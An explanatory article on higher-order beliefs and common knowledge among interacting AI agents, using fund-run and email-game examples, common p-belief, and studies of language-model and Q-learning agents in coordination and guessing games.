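# Higher-order beliefs among interacting AI agents

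## Beliefs about beliefs and why they change what agents do

A higher-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. An "agent" here is any person or program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and a "belief" is a probability that it acts on. Higher-order beliefs matter whenever an agent's best choice depends on what others choose, because the others also act on their own beliefs. Economists use them to explain bank runs, currency crises, bargaining and how people settle on conventions. Programs that trade, advise and negotiate for people now face the same situations, and researchers have begun to test them in the same games.

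### Two agents in a fund

Two agents, A and B, hold money in the same fund. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stay or withdraw. Withdrawing always pays 2. If the fund is sound, staying pays 3 when both stay, but an agent that stays alone gets 0 because the fund has to sell its assets at a loss to pay the one that leaves. If the fund is unsound, staying always pays 0.

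Suppose A is certain that the fund is sound and assigns probability p to B staying. Staying is then worth 3p on average and withdrawing is worth 2, so A stays only if p is above 2/3. But B will certainly withdraw if it thinks the fund is unsound. So if A is only 60% sure that B thinks the fund is sound, p is at most 0.6, staying is worth at most 1.8, and A withdraws. A does this despite its own certainty about the fund, because it is unsure what B believes. B may be just as certain that the fund is sound, and if it has the same doubt about A, both withdraw and each gets 2 instead of 3.

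A's opinion of the fund is a first-order belief. What A thinks B believes about the fund is a second-order belief, and what A thinks B thinks A believes is a third-order belief. Third-order beliefs can also make the fund fail. Suppose A is sure that the fund is sound and that B agrees, but thinks B is only 60% sure that A agrees. By the arithmetic above, A should expect B to withdraw, and so should withdraw too. These orders of belief continue without limit, and a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Real agents reason through only a limited number of these steps, and level-k models classify them by that number.

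Economists distinguish uncertainty about the fundamental, which is the feature of the world that sets the payoffs (here, the soundness of the fund), from strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other agents will do. Together they can make an agent withdraw when neither would alone. Suppose A is 90% sure the fund is sound and thinks B has a 70% chance of staying if it is. Staying would be worth 3 × 0.9, or 2.7, if A doubted only the fund, and 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, if it doubted only B. Both are better than withdrawing. With both doubts, staying is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 1.89, so A withdraws. An auditor who inspects the books can resolve A's doubt about the fund, but this doesn't reduce A's doubt about B unless A has some reason to think that B has read the audit.

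### Two outcomes that hold themselves up

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. When the fund is sound, there are two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, both stay, and in the other, both withdraw. If one stays and the other withdraws, either could do better by switching.

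Those definitions don't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Staying together is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both agents more (3 each instead of 2). Withdrawing is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw. For that agent, withdrawing is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.5 on average. The same option can meet both standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a game in which Ann and Bob get 3 each if they both choose one option, 1 each if they both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. Ann should choose the first option if she thinks the chance that Bob will choose it is above one in four, so that option is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The fund is fragile because the payoff from withdrawing is high. If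 that payoff were 1 instead of 2, an agent would need only a one-in-three chance that the other stays to justify staying itself, so staying would be risk-dominant as well.

The decisions in the fund are strategic complements, meaning that each agent has more reason to act a certain way as more of the others do. Bank withdrawals are also strategic complements. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) recounts that depositors asked Silicon Valley Bank for more than $40 billion in a single day during its collapse in March 2023. The rush for cash sped up the asset sales that helped bring the bank down. When decisions are strategic substitutes, an agent has less reason to act a certain way as more of the others do. A driver has less reason to take a road that many others are taking, and a producer has less reason to expand when rivals are expanding. Higher-order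 beliefs matter in both cases. With complements, suspecting that others will leave is a reason to leave, and suspecting that they suspect the same of others is a further reason, so doubts at every order push in the same direction. With substitutes, the direction alternates from one order to the next. If I expect you to avoid the road, I take it, but if I expect you to foresee that, I have to reconsider whether you will be there.

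### How one "type" holds an endless hierarchy

An infinite chain of beliefs is hard to calculate with. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In a game of 30 players, each player has to form expectations about the payoffs of the 29 others, then about the 29 expectations that each of them holds (841 in total), and the number keeps growing quickly with each further level.

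Harsanyi avoided specifying each level of beliefs separately by giving each player a type, a single label for everything private to that player, including its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types. Those types include beliefs too, so a player's type determines its whole hierarchy of beliefs about others' beliefs. The theorist only has to write down one probability distribution over combinations of types.

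The fund shows how this works. Suppose a sound fund publishes an audit, which may reach both agents or only one of them, and an unsound fund publishes nothing. Each agent then has two types, one that has read the audit and one that has not, with these joint probabilities:

| | B has read it | B has not |
|---|---|---|
| **A has read it** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **A has not** | 0.2 | 0.3 (fund unsound) |

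If A has read the audit, it is certain that the fund is sound, and its second-order belief is that there is a 0.3/0.5 = 60% chance that B has read it too. For the third order, A reasons that B is 60% sure that A has read the audit if B has read it, and 40% sure if B has not. Every further order can be calculated from the same four numbers.

The outcome depends on what each agent believes about the other. An agent that has not read the audit thinks the fund is only 40% likely to be sound, so it withdraws. An agent that has read it therefore sees at most a 60% chance that the other will stay, and withdraws too. Both withdraw even in the three cases out of ten in which both have read that the fund is sound. If the chance that both have read the audit rises to 0.4, with 0.1 for each case in which only one has, a reader is 80% sure that the other is also a reader, though the fund is no sounder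 than before. Staying is then worth 2.4 to a reader if readers stay, which creates a second equilibrium in which they do.

This simplification assumes that all the players know the table. Harsanyi saw that players' beliefs might not fit any single distribution, and extended the theory to cover that case. That is the case to worry about with programs built by separate firms, because nobody has given them a common table.

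### How an artificial agent comes to act on beliefs

A program can act as if it had beliefs about others by reasoning about them in text, by learning from rewards that their actions affect, or by recalling a game from its training data. The experiments mostly involve language models and reinforcement learning agents, and recall complicates the experiments on language models.

A language-model agent is a program that sends a written description of a situation to a large language model, a system trained to predict text, and takes the agent's action from the reply. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), for example, each depositor is an agent that turns a structured description of its circumstances into one action and a short explanation. The researchers did not train these agents on data from bank runs, and found that attempts to tune them made them less realistic.

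In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues built investors in the same way from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model. Each investor was a separate call to the model, with a prompt that gave a mutual fund's payoffs as a formula and required a one-word answer, redeem or stay. Such an agent has to work out its beliefs about the others on the spot or bring them from its training. Its written reasoning often includes a guess about what the others will do, and the researchers used another language model to extract and sort these guesses. They preferred this to asking the agents afterwards, when an agent might make up a justification. The written reasoning is useful evidence, though it can also omit part of what influenced the agent's decision.

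A model that can reason about another agent's motives may not do so. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents buy services from better-informed GPT-5.1 sellers, who knew whether a buyer needed a treatment that cost the seller 6 to provide or one that cost 2. In one version, buyers could verify which treatment they had received, so a seller did best by recommending the one with the larger markup. A buyer that considers the seller's incentives should compare the markups and trust a seller whose two markups are equal. The model answered every comprehension question about the rules correctly, but as buyers its agents looked at how low the prices were rather than at the incentives the markups created, which left them open to fraud.

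A Q-learning agent does nothing of this sort. It keeps an estimated value Q for each action a in each situation s, usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes tries another at random. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · reward

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest reward moves the estimate. (Versions for longer games add a term for future rewards.) Anand and colleagues set α at 0.1 and trained their agents for 500,000 rounds. Each agent explored by acting at random in about 100,000 of those rounds. The agents never saw the payoff formula, only the rewards.

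If such an agent is in the two-agent fund, the fund is sound, and the other agent stays a share p of the time, its estimate for staying will fluctuate around 3p and its estimate for withdrawing will settle at 2. It therefore tends to stay when p is above 2/3, the same cutoff that A reached by reasoning about B, even though it has no representation of B. Anand and colleagues note that Q-learning treats other agents' actions as part of the environment.

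The two agents stop behaving alike when something changes. A language-model agent that learns a rumour has reached B can work out that B may withdraw, and act first. The Q-learning agent responds only once its rewards have changed, unless the rumour was among the situations it trained on. It can also keep withdrawing long after the other agent has gone back to staying. Suppose its estimate for staying is 3 and the other agent withdraws four times in a row while it stays. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls to 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and then 1.97, just below the 2 it gets by withdrawing. It then withdraws each time and learns nothing more about staying until it happens to try it again.

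To separate difficulty reasoning about the fundamental from difficulty reasoning about other agents, Anand and colleagues first tested each kind of investor alone. Redeeming paid 1, and staying paid twice the fundamental, a number between 0 and 1, less whatever other investors' redemptions had cost the fund. Alone, both kinds switched from redeeming to staying at about 0.5, the correct threshold, so both could value a fund when nobody else's choice mattered. With 30 active investors in a fund of 50, staying at a fundamental of 0.6 pays 1.2 if none of the other 29 redeem but about 0.79 if they all do. The right choice depends on the other investors for fundamentals from one half to a little over three quarters, and this is the range in which the two kinds of agent behaved differently.

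Results from language models are harder to interpret because bank runs and coordination games are common in textbooks, and a model may reproduce the textbook answer without working anything out. Anand and colleagues argue that this did not happen in their experiment, because their language-model investors split in the middle range, some redeeming and some staying, whereas models retrieving a known solution would not. This is weak evidence, because the textbook solution there is that both outcomes are possible, so a model that had memorised it would still have to pick one. Their stronger evidence is that the results stayed qualitatively the same when they removed the financial story from the prompt, although a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs alone.

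Both kinds of agent are already used in finance. Trial-and-error learning is common in algorithmic trading, according to Anand and colleagues. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes institutions starting to deploy agents built on language models in trading, portfolio management and decentralised finance, where code on a blockchain replaces a bank or broker. Such agents can interact without communicating, since each one's trades move the prices that the others see. Among consumer products, Fu and colleagues point to Ant Group's Ma Xiaocai, which recommends investments to tens of millions of users of the payment app Alipay, and to Intuit's Credit Karma app inside ChatGPT, which suggests credit products. People can still refuse these systems' advice, but when one system advises tens of millions of people, how useful its advice is to one person can depend on what it has told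 the others.

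## Common knowledge and what is lost when it is only approximate

Giving many agents the same information does not by itself let them coordinate on it. Suppose a professor offers each of her students $10 if they all write down the name of the same US state, without conferring, and rules out the state they are in. Before they write, she tells the class that she grew up in Maine. The students will probably write "Maine" and win. If she instead whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they all know the same fact, but none has much reason to expect the others to write "Maine". *Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017), a survey of the philosophical debate, takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Greco. In a further version of his, the professor whispers to each student that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows she has. Now all the students know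 that all of them know, yet each thinks that every other student believes nobody else was told.

An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the world that the agent's information leaves open. A fact F is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it, written K(F). F is common knowledge when K(F), K(K(F)), K(K(K(F))) and every longer string are true.

An announcement can therefore be useful even if it tells nobody anything new about the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), some diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. Suppose two diners are messy. Each can already see a messy face, so the announcement doesn't tell her whether her own is messy,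 and neither wipes her face at the first ring. But each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, realized that she herself was messy, and wiped her face at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not have made this inference without the announcement, because neither would have known that the other knew anyone was messy.

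### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Common knowledge is hard to create through private messages. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. It was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026). In the version in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn, but an attack by one alone fails. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and the messengers between them may get lost.

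The generals want a plan under which they sometimes attack together and never attack alone. Suppose such a plan exists, and take the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, since otherwise the sender would sometimes attack alone. So the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needed the fewest, and no such plan exists.

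Engineers get around this by accepting a small chance of disagreement. In an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch, one program picks a secret random number between 1 and R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and attaches it to what it sends. Each program counts how many levels of "I know that you know" it has reached through the messages, and acts if its count is at least the secret number. The counts differ by at most one, so the programs disagree only if the number equals the higher count. The chance of this is at most 1 in R, even if an adversary who cannot see the number chooses which messages to drop. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no algorithm can do better, so ten rounds leave a 10% risk of disagreement.

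### Why no number of confirmations makes it safe to stay

Those programs follow whatever rule their designer gives them. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) poses a similar problem for players who choose for themselves. In the two-agent fund, withdrawing pays 2, while staying pays 3 if the fund is sound and both agents stay, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2 from each of these payoffs gives the later version of Rubinstein's game that Lederman sets out, so the fund can stand in for it.

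A fair coin determines whether the fund is sound, and only A sees the result. If the fund is sound, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to stay.

| Agent | Messages sent | What the agent should think | Most that staying can be worth |
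|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | The fund is unsound | 0 |
| B | 0 | 91% likely that the fund is unsound, 9% that A's message got lost | 0.27 |
| A | 1 | 53% likely that B has sent 0, and so withdraws | 1.42 |
| B | 1 | 53% likely that A has sent only 1, and so withdraws | 1.42 |
| A | 2 | 53% likely that B has sent only 1, and so withdraws | 1.42 |

The 53% comes from comparing two explanations for silence. If A has sent one message and heard nothing, either that message was lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and B's reply was lost (probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09). The chance that A's own message was lost is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. In that case B has heard nothing and withdraws, so the chance that B stays in is at most 47%, and A needs 67% to stay in. A therefore withdraws, which gives B the same reason to withdraw after one reply, and the argument repeats for every later message.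 The agents can exchange a hundred confirmations, so that each knows the fund is sound, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, and both still withdraw. A more reliable network does not help, because with a loss rate of ε, the chance that the sender's own message was the one lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half.

This unravelling depends on self-interest. A single owner of both programs could instruct A to stay whenever the fund is sound and B to stay whenever it has received at least one message. In a sound fund, both would stay nine times out of ten, for an average total of 5.6, compared with 4 if both always withdrew. But A would get 0 in the tenth case, so if it acted in its own interest, it would withdraw whenever it received no reply. Morris and Shin conclude that programs bound to a protocol can coordinate under much weaker conditions than agents who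 decide for themselves at the last moment.

### When nearly common knowledge is enough

Even self-interested agents can do well with an unreliable network if A's computer sends one message and B's computer sends nothing back. If B stays whenever the message arrives, A is 90% sure that B will stay, so staying is worth 2.7 to A. When the message does arrive, B knows that the fund is sound and that A is staying, so staying is worth 3 to B. Both staying is now an equilibrium. An agent that asks for a receipt and doesn't get one is only 47% sure that its message arrived, compared with 90% if it had never asked.

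Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, supplied the concept that separates the two cases. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on at every order. Suppose a set of strategies is an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, and each agent would do strictly worse by departing from it. With finitely many agents and actions, common p-belief in the payoffs is then enough to preserve the equilibrium for some p below 1. In the fund, that p is 2/3. A single message that arrives makes soundness common 90%-belief, so the agents can stay. With endless confirmations, soundness is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many confirmations get through.

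Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, describes a test for common p-belief that is equivalent to checking the infinite list of beliefs. The test is to find an event such that, whenever it occurs, every agent is at least p sure that it has occurred and at least p sure of the fact. The arrival of the single message is such an event. In the earlier audit example, "both have read it" is another, for p up to 60% in the original table and up to 80% in the revised one, which is why only the revised table allowed readers to stay. Morris warns that a single chain, in which A is p-sure that B is p-sure that A is p-sure and so on, isn't enough. Common p-belief is about what both agents believe at once, and an agent can be 60% sure of each of two things without being 60% sure of both.

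Payoffs matter as much as communication. If withdrawing paid 1 instead of 2, an agent would need only a one-in-three chance that the other stays, and A's 47% after an unanswered message would be more than enough. For any p below one half, Morris and Shin report a bound, due to Kajii and Morris, on how often a likely fact fails to be common p-belief. With p at one third, if a fund is unsound 5% of the time, its soundness is common p-belief at least 90% of the time under any message system, provided the agents start from the same probabilities. Bad communication is therefore most dangerous where staying is not risk-dominant.

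Near-common knowledge can be useless when agents choose from a continuous range of actions. Morris and Shin imagine the generals, now retired, meeting on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet, but each cares most about being close to the other. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 90% of the time. Each does best by going to the average of the places the other might be, weighted by probability. The distance between the first general's dry spot and wet spot must therefore be 80% of the distance between the second general's, and the second's must be 80% of the first's. Both distances must then be zero, so the generals go to the same spot in all weathers, even if the forecast is right 99% of the time. The theorem of Monderer and Samet does not apply because the generals can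 choose any point on the street.

### How distant doubts can decide the outcome

An action is rationalizable if an agent could choose it while certain that everyone maximises their expected payoff, certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. The rationalizable actions are those left after deleting every action that isn't a best response to any belief about what the others will do, then repeating the process with the remaining actions. When it is common knowledge that the fund is sound, this process deletes nothing, so both staying and withdrawing are rationalizable.

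The economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that small changes in beliefs can remove this openness. For any rationalizable action and any finite order of belief, one can alter an agent's beliefs beyond that order, leaving those up to it practically unchanged, so that the action becomes the only rationalizable one. Their theorem assumes that each action would be the best one in some conceivable circumstances, whatever the others did. In the email game, a remote doubt about soundness makes withdrawing the only rationalizable action.

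A different doubt can make staying the only rationalizable choice. Suppose there is a remote possibility that someone has guaranteed the fund, so that staying pays 3 whatever the other agent does. An agent that knows of the guarantee stays. An agent that is 70% sure the other knows of it expects at least 2.1 from staying, so it stays too. So does an agent that knows there is no guarantee but is 70% sure the other is in the position just described. An agent a hundred such steps along is certain there is no guarantee, certain that the other is certain, and so on through nearly a hundred orders, yet its only rationalizable choice is still to stay.

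Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem is compatible with Monderer and Samet's result because the two measure closeness to common knowledge differently. Weinstein and Yildiz allow beliefs that match common knowledge up to the hundredth order and depart from it completely afterwards, whereas Monderer and Samet use common p-belief, which limits doubt at every order. Someone who has checked two agents' beliefs about each other only to the tenth order therefore can't yet predict what they will do. Someone who can show that both agents know the message system to be 90% reliable, with no confirmations, can at least show that staying is an equilibrium. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem also implies that in global games, where slight private noise about the fundamental leaves only one outcome, a different pattern of doubt could have left the other.

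### Whether real agents follow the chain

These results assume agents that can reason through any number of steps, which people can't do. Lederman cites experiments in which people performed at about chance when remembering reports that nested six attitudes, such as "he thinks that she wants him to believe". In the email version of the fund, an agent A that has sent ten messages needs 20 steps of deletion to rule out staying. If it stops after five, it hasn't ruled out staying and may stay if it expects B to. The paradox mostly disappears for agents that stop early and have exchanged many messages, but it remains if they have exchanged only one or two.

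The result also depends on the exchange having no fixed end. Rubinstein pointed out that agents can coordinate if the messages are sure to stop at some set number. Whoever sends the last message expects no reply, so it remains 90% sure that the message arrived even when it hears nothing back. Lederman observes that real communication always has such a limit, and that the strangeness of the prediction may be a reason to doubt the assumption that everyone is certain of everyone's rationality. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all at once.

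Q-learning agents might learn to withdraw without doing any reasoning. Suppose they play the email version repeatedly and begin by staying. B's estimated payoff from staying after no message falls towards 0.27, so B learns to withdraw in that case. A's estimated payoff from staying after one unanswered message then falls towards 1.42, and withdrawal spreads to longer exchanges one message at a time. It should spread slowly, because long exchanges are rare. A's computer sends ten or more messages in about 15% of sound cases, and thirty or more in about 0.2%.

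People do respond to higher-order beliefs a step or two up. Bosworth (2016), in *The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination*, had people play a version of the stag hunt, in which investing together is best for both players but investing alone is costly. Players were especially willing to invest when they believed their partners thought them likely to invest. But players who learned that a partner thought them unlikely to invest behaved like those who didn't know what their partners thought, so revealing beliefs could help a great deal and did little harm. The experiment is better evidence for attention to second-order beliefs than for anything like the 20 steps.

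### Public events and shared logs

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that people get something like common knowledge from their surroundings, without working through the levels. On his account there has to be some state of affairs, such as the professor speaking aloud to the class, that meets four conditions, which Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, set out:

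- If it holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
- Anyone with reason to believe that it holds has reason to believe that the others do too.
- It gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question (that the professor is from Maine).
- The agents share standards of reasoning, so that each can expect the others to draw the conclusions that it draws.

Together these generate reasons to believe at every order. The students needn't form all those beliefs, any more than someone who believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus needs to consider separately whether anyone has seen him exactly 14 times. (The Santa example is Lederman's.)

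Lewis's conditions can hold where common knowledge in the strict sense fails. In Lederman's sailboat case, two contestants look at a boat with a mast 300 cm tall, and each can press a button. If both press and the mast is taller than 100 cm, they win $1,000 each, but a contestant who presses alone loses $100. Suppose each knows that their judgements of height can differ by 10 cm. One who sees 300 cm can't rule out that the other sees 290, and that the other can't rule out that the first sees 280, and after 20 such steps the height is down to 100. It is therefore not common knowledge that the mast is over 100 cm, although anyone can see that it is. Bozdag and Roy reply that contestants who can't rule out a short mast can still have good reason, at every order, to believe that it is tall, which explains why the fact seems public. The decision to press still depends on probability, but it is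 easy here because a contestant who is sure about the mast needs only a one-in-eleven chance that the other will press.

For AI agents, an entry in a shared log can work like the professor's announcement if every agent loads the log before acting and knows that the others do. An entry that agents could read, but might not, is closer to a whisper. The reading doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If two agents each read the entry 95% of the time, independently of each other, and both know this rate, then when both have read it they have common 95%-belief that both have done so, which is well above what the fund requires. Adding a round of acknowledgements could make matters worse, because an agent that doesn't receive one may doubt what the other knows.

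Uncertain delays can also prevent coordination. Morris and Shin consider two generals whose clocks are not synchronised and whose messages always arrive, either at once or slightly late. If a general loses more from a moment of attacking alone than he gains from a moment of attacking together, each wants to wait a little longer to be sure of not going first, and in the only equilibrium neither ever attacks. Agents with a shared clock could avoid this by logging a time to act.

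A log of facts also doesn't determine what each agent will do with them. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) considers two agents that start with the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. Even when both starting values are common knowledge, an agent's choice becomes common knowledge only if its strategy is common knowledge too. Agents from different developers may have the same log without having common knowledge of each other's strategies.

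Telling every agent the same fact in its prompt does not by itself make the fact common knowledge. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception among AI agents, one agent knows which room is deadly. In one variation, a sentence added to the other agents' prompts says that somebody knows, and the informed agent's briefing is changed to say that the others are aware that somebody knows. *Four Bridges* describes the result as common knowledge that someone is informed. But the added sentences alone don't tell one uninformed agent that the other uninformed agents have read the same thing, so the higher-order beliefs depend on each agent assuming that the prompts match.

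Experiments that give language-model agents the same fact publicly in one condition and privately in another are hard to find. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) comes close. It had models play a game based on the board game *Dixit*, in which a storyteller gives a clue to a picture card and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the card. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both 2025 models, had the same set of stories, which a third model lacked, so one player could recognize an allusion to a story when another could not. In one condition, the two models learned that they shared the stories. In the other, they had to infer this with the help of a memory of the last three rounds.

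GPT-5 alluded to the stories in 93% of its clues when it was told that they were shared and in 20% when it wasn't, and its average score as storyteller fell from 4.8 to 1.2. Gemini's rate fell only from 96% to 83%, and it scored slightly better when it wasn't told. Models that weren't told rarely recognised in their written reasoning that the stories were shared (5% of the time for Gemini and 10% for GPT-5). Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories in Gemini's prompt influenced its clues without Gemini realising why that might be useful. An observer who saw only the clues could have mistaken this influence for a second-order belief.

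## How many steps of reasoning agents take in guessing games

Guessing games are the usual way to measure how many steps of reasoning an agent takes, because each further step leads to a different answer. They grew out of a comparison the economist John Maynard Keynes made in 1936 between professional investors and entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average picks of all the entrants. An entrant therefore ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. The others are doing the same, so she has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes believed that some people carry this reasoning to the fourth degree, the fifth, and higher.

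The number a player picks in the guessing game can reveal how many degrees of reasoning the player went through, unlike a choice of faces. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so two-thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to go higher. A player who thinks the others have seen this expects an average of at most 66.7, and so shouldn't go above 44.4. A player who thinks the others have taken that second step too shouldn't go above 29.6. The same deletion process removed nothing in the case of the sound fund, but here twelve rounds bring the ceiling below 1, and only 0 is left if the process never stops.

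Everyone naming 0 is also the only equilibrium. If all the players named the same higher number, any one of them could win outright by going a little lower. (When the rules allow only whole numbers, a large group has a second equilibrium in which everyone names 1.)

### Levels and mixtures of levels

Level-k models assume that players stop reasoning early. A level-0 player picks at random, so its guess is 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

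It is odd to assume that everyone else stops exactly one step before you do. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, has each player expect a mixture of all the shallower types. The number of steps that players take follows a Poisson distribution with average τ, so the share taking j steps, f(j), is proportional to τ^j / j!. A player that takes k steps leaves out anyone as deep as itself or deeper and rescales the rest. Its guess, as Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, write it for the general case, is

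s_k = (2/3) × [f(0)·s_0 + … + f(k−1)·s_(k−1)] / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)]

With τ at 1.5, a player that takes two steps thinks that 40% of the others take none and 60% take one. It expects an average of 40 and names 26.7. The two models soon part ways:

| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
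| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, even a player with unlimited depth guesses no lower than 22.3, because it knows that most of the others reason only a few steps. That is also the winning number in this population, whose average guess is 33.5. Guessing 0 would be correct against perfectly rational opponents, but this population doesn't include any.

A deep reasoner can also lose because it mostly sees players who reason about as deeply as it does. Ebrahimi and colleagues study agents that judge their rivals from a feed or leaderboard with this bias. If a player's visibility halves with each step of distance from an agent's own depth, and τ is 1.5, every agent acts as if τ were 3. The deepest reasoners then name about 15.9 when the winning number is about 21.6, so they lose to agents that take three steps and name 20.6. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the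 same effect in simulations where agents saw only a noisy leaderboard of published guesses. They point out that an engineer chooses this visibility setting for an AI agent that relies on automated summaries of its rivals.

### What people guess

Nagel (1995) ran the pioneering experiments with students, whose average guess was 36.7. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody chose 0 in the games with a multiplier of two-thirds or one-half, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (2002) combined results from larger contests, including one in the *Financial Times*. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024) gives averages of 23.1 for newspaper readers and 17.2 for game theorists.

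The targets, two-thirds of those three averages, were 24.5, 15.4 and 11.4. The level-k guess closest to the target was level 2 among the students, level 3 among the newspaper readers and level 4 among the theorists. A guess of 0 would have missed by more than 11 even among the theorists. When the same people play several rounds and see the results, their guesses move towards 0, so the best guess falls too.

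A high guess can come from misunderstanding the game rather than from a low opinion of the other players. With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number, so 0 can't lose, and a player needs no beliefs about the opponent to choose it. Yet in the two-player experiments of Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), only 10% of the students and 37% of the audience members at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. Presumably, many players in larger groups have misunderstood the game too.

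### How language models' guesses changed

The first language models to play guessing games reasoned fewer steps ahead than people. Lu analysed 150 games among 2023 models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and put their average depth between level 0 and level 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, average guesses ranged from 39 for GPT-3.5 to 60 for Llama 2. GPT-4 mostly guessed around 44, which isn't a level-k guess but is the upper limit after two rounds of deletion. The number of steps a model is said to take therefore depends on where one assumes the model started.

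Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, guess much lower. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) had three reasoning models and three standard models play three games 100 times each, and fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to their choices. The first game was the guessing game with 11 players. In the second, two players have different ranges and targets. For example, the first player names a number from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the second's number, while the second names a number from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the first's. The first player's guesses at successive levels are 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100, so a player can't follow the levels just by naming lower and lower numbers.

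The third was the 11–20 money request game. Each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player that asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A player that ignores the other asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. The estimates of τ, the average number of steps, were:

| | Two-thirds of the average | Two-player guessing | 11–20 |
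|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee left two standard models out of the second game because they almost never found the best response, even when told what the other player would do. They conclude that reasoning models often match or exceed human depth. That holds for the first two games, though Gemini's lead over people disappears in the second. In the 11–20 game people were far ahead of every model by this measure. (A level-k fit puts Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about level with people there, because its choices clustered at both shallow and deep levels.)

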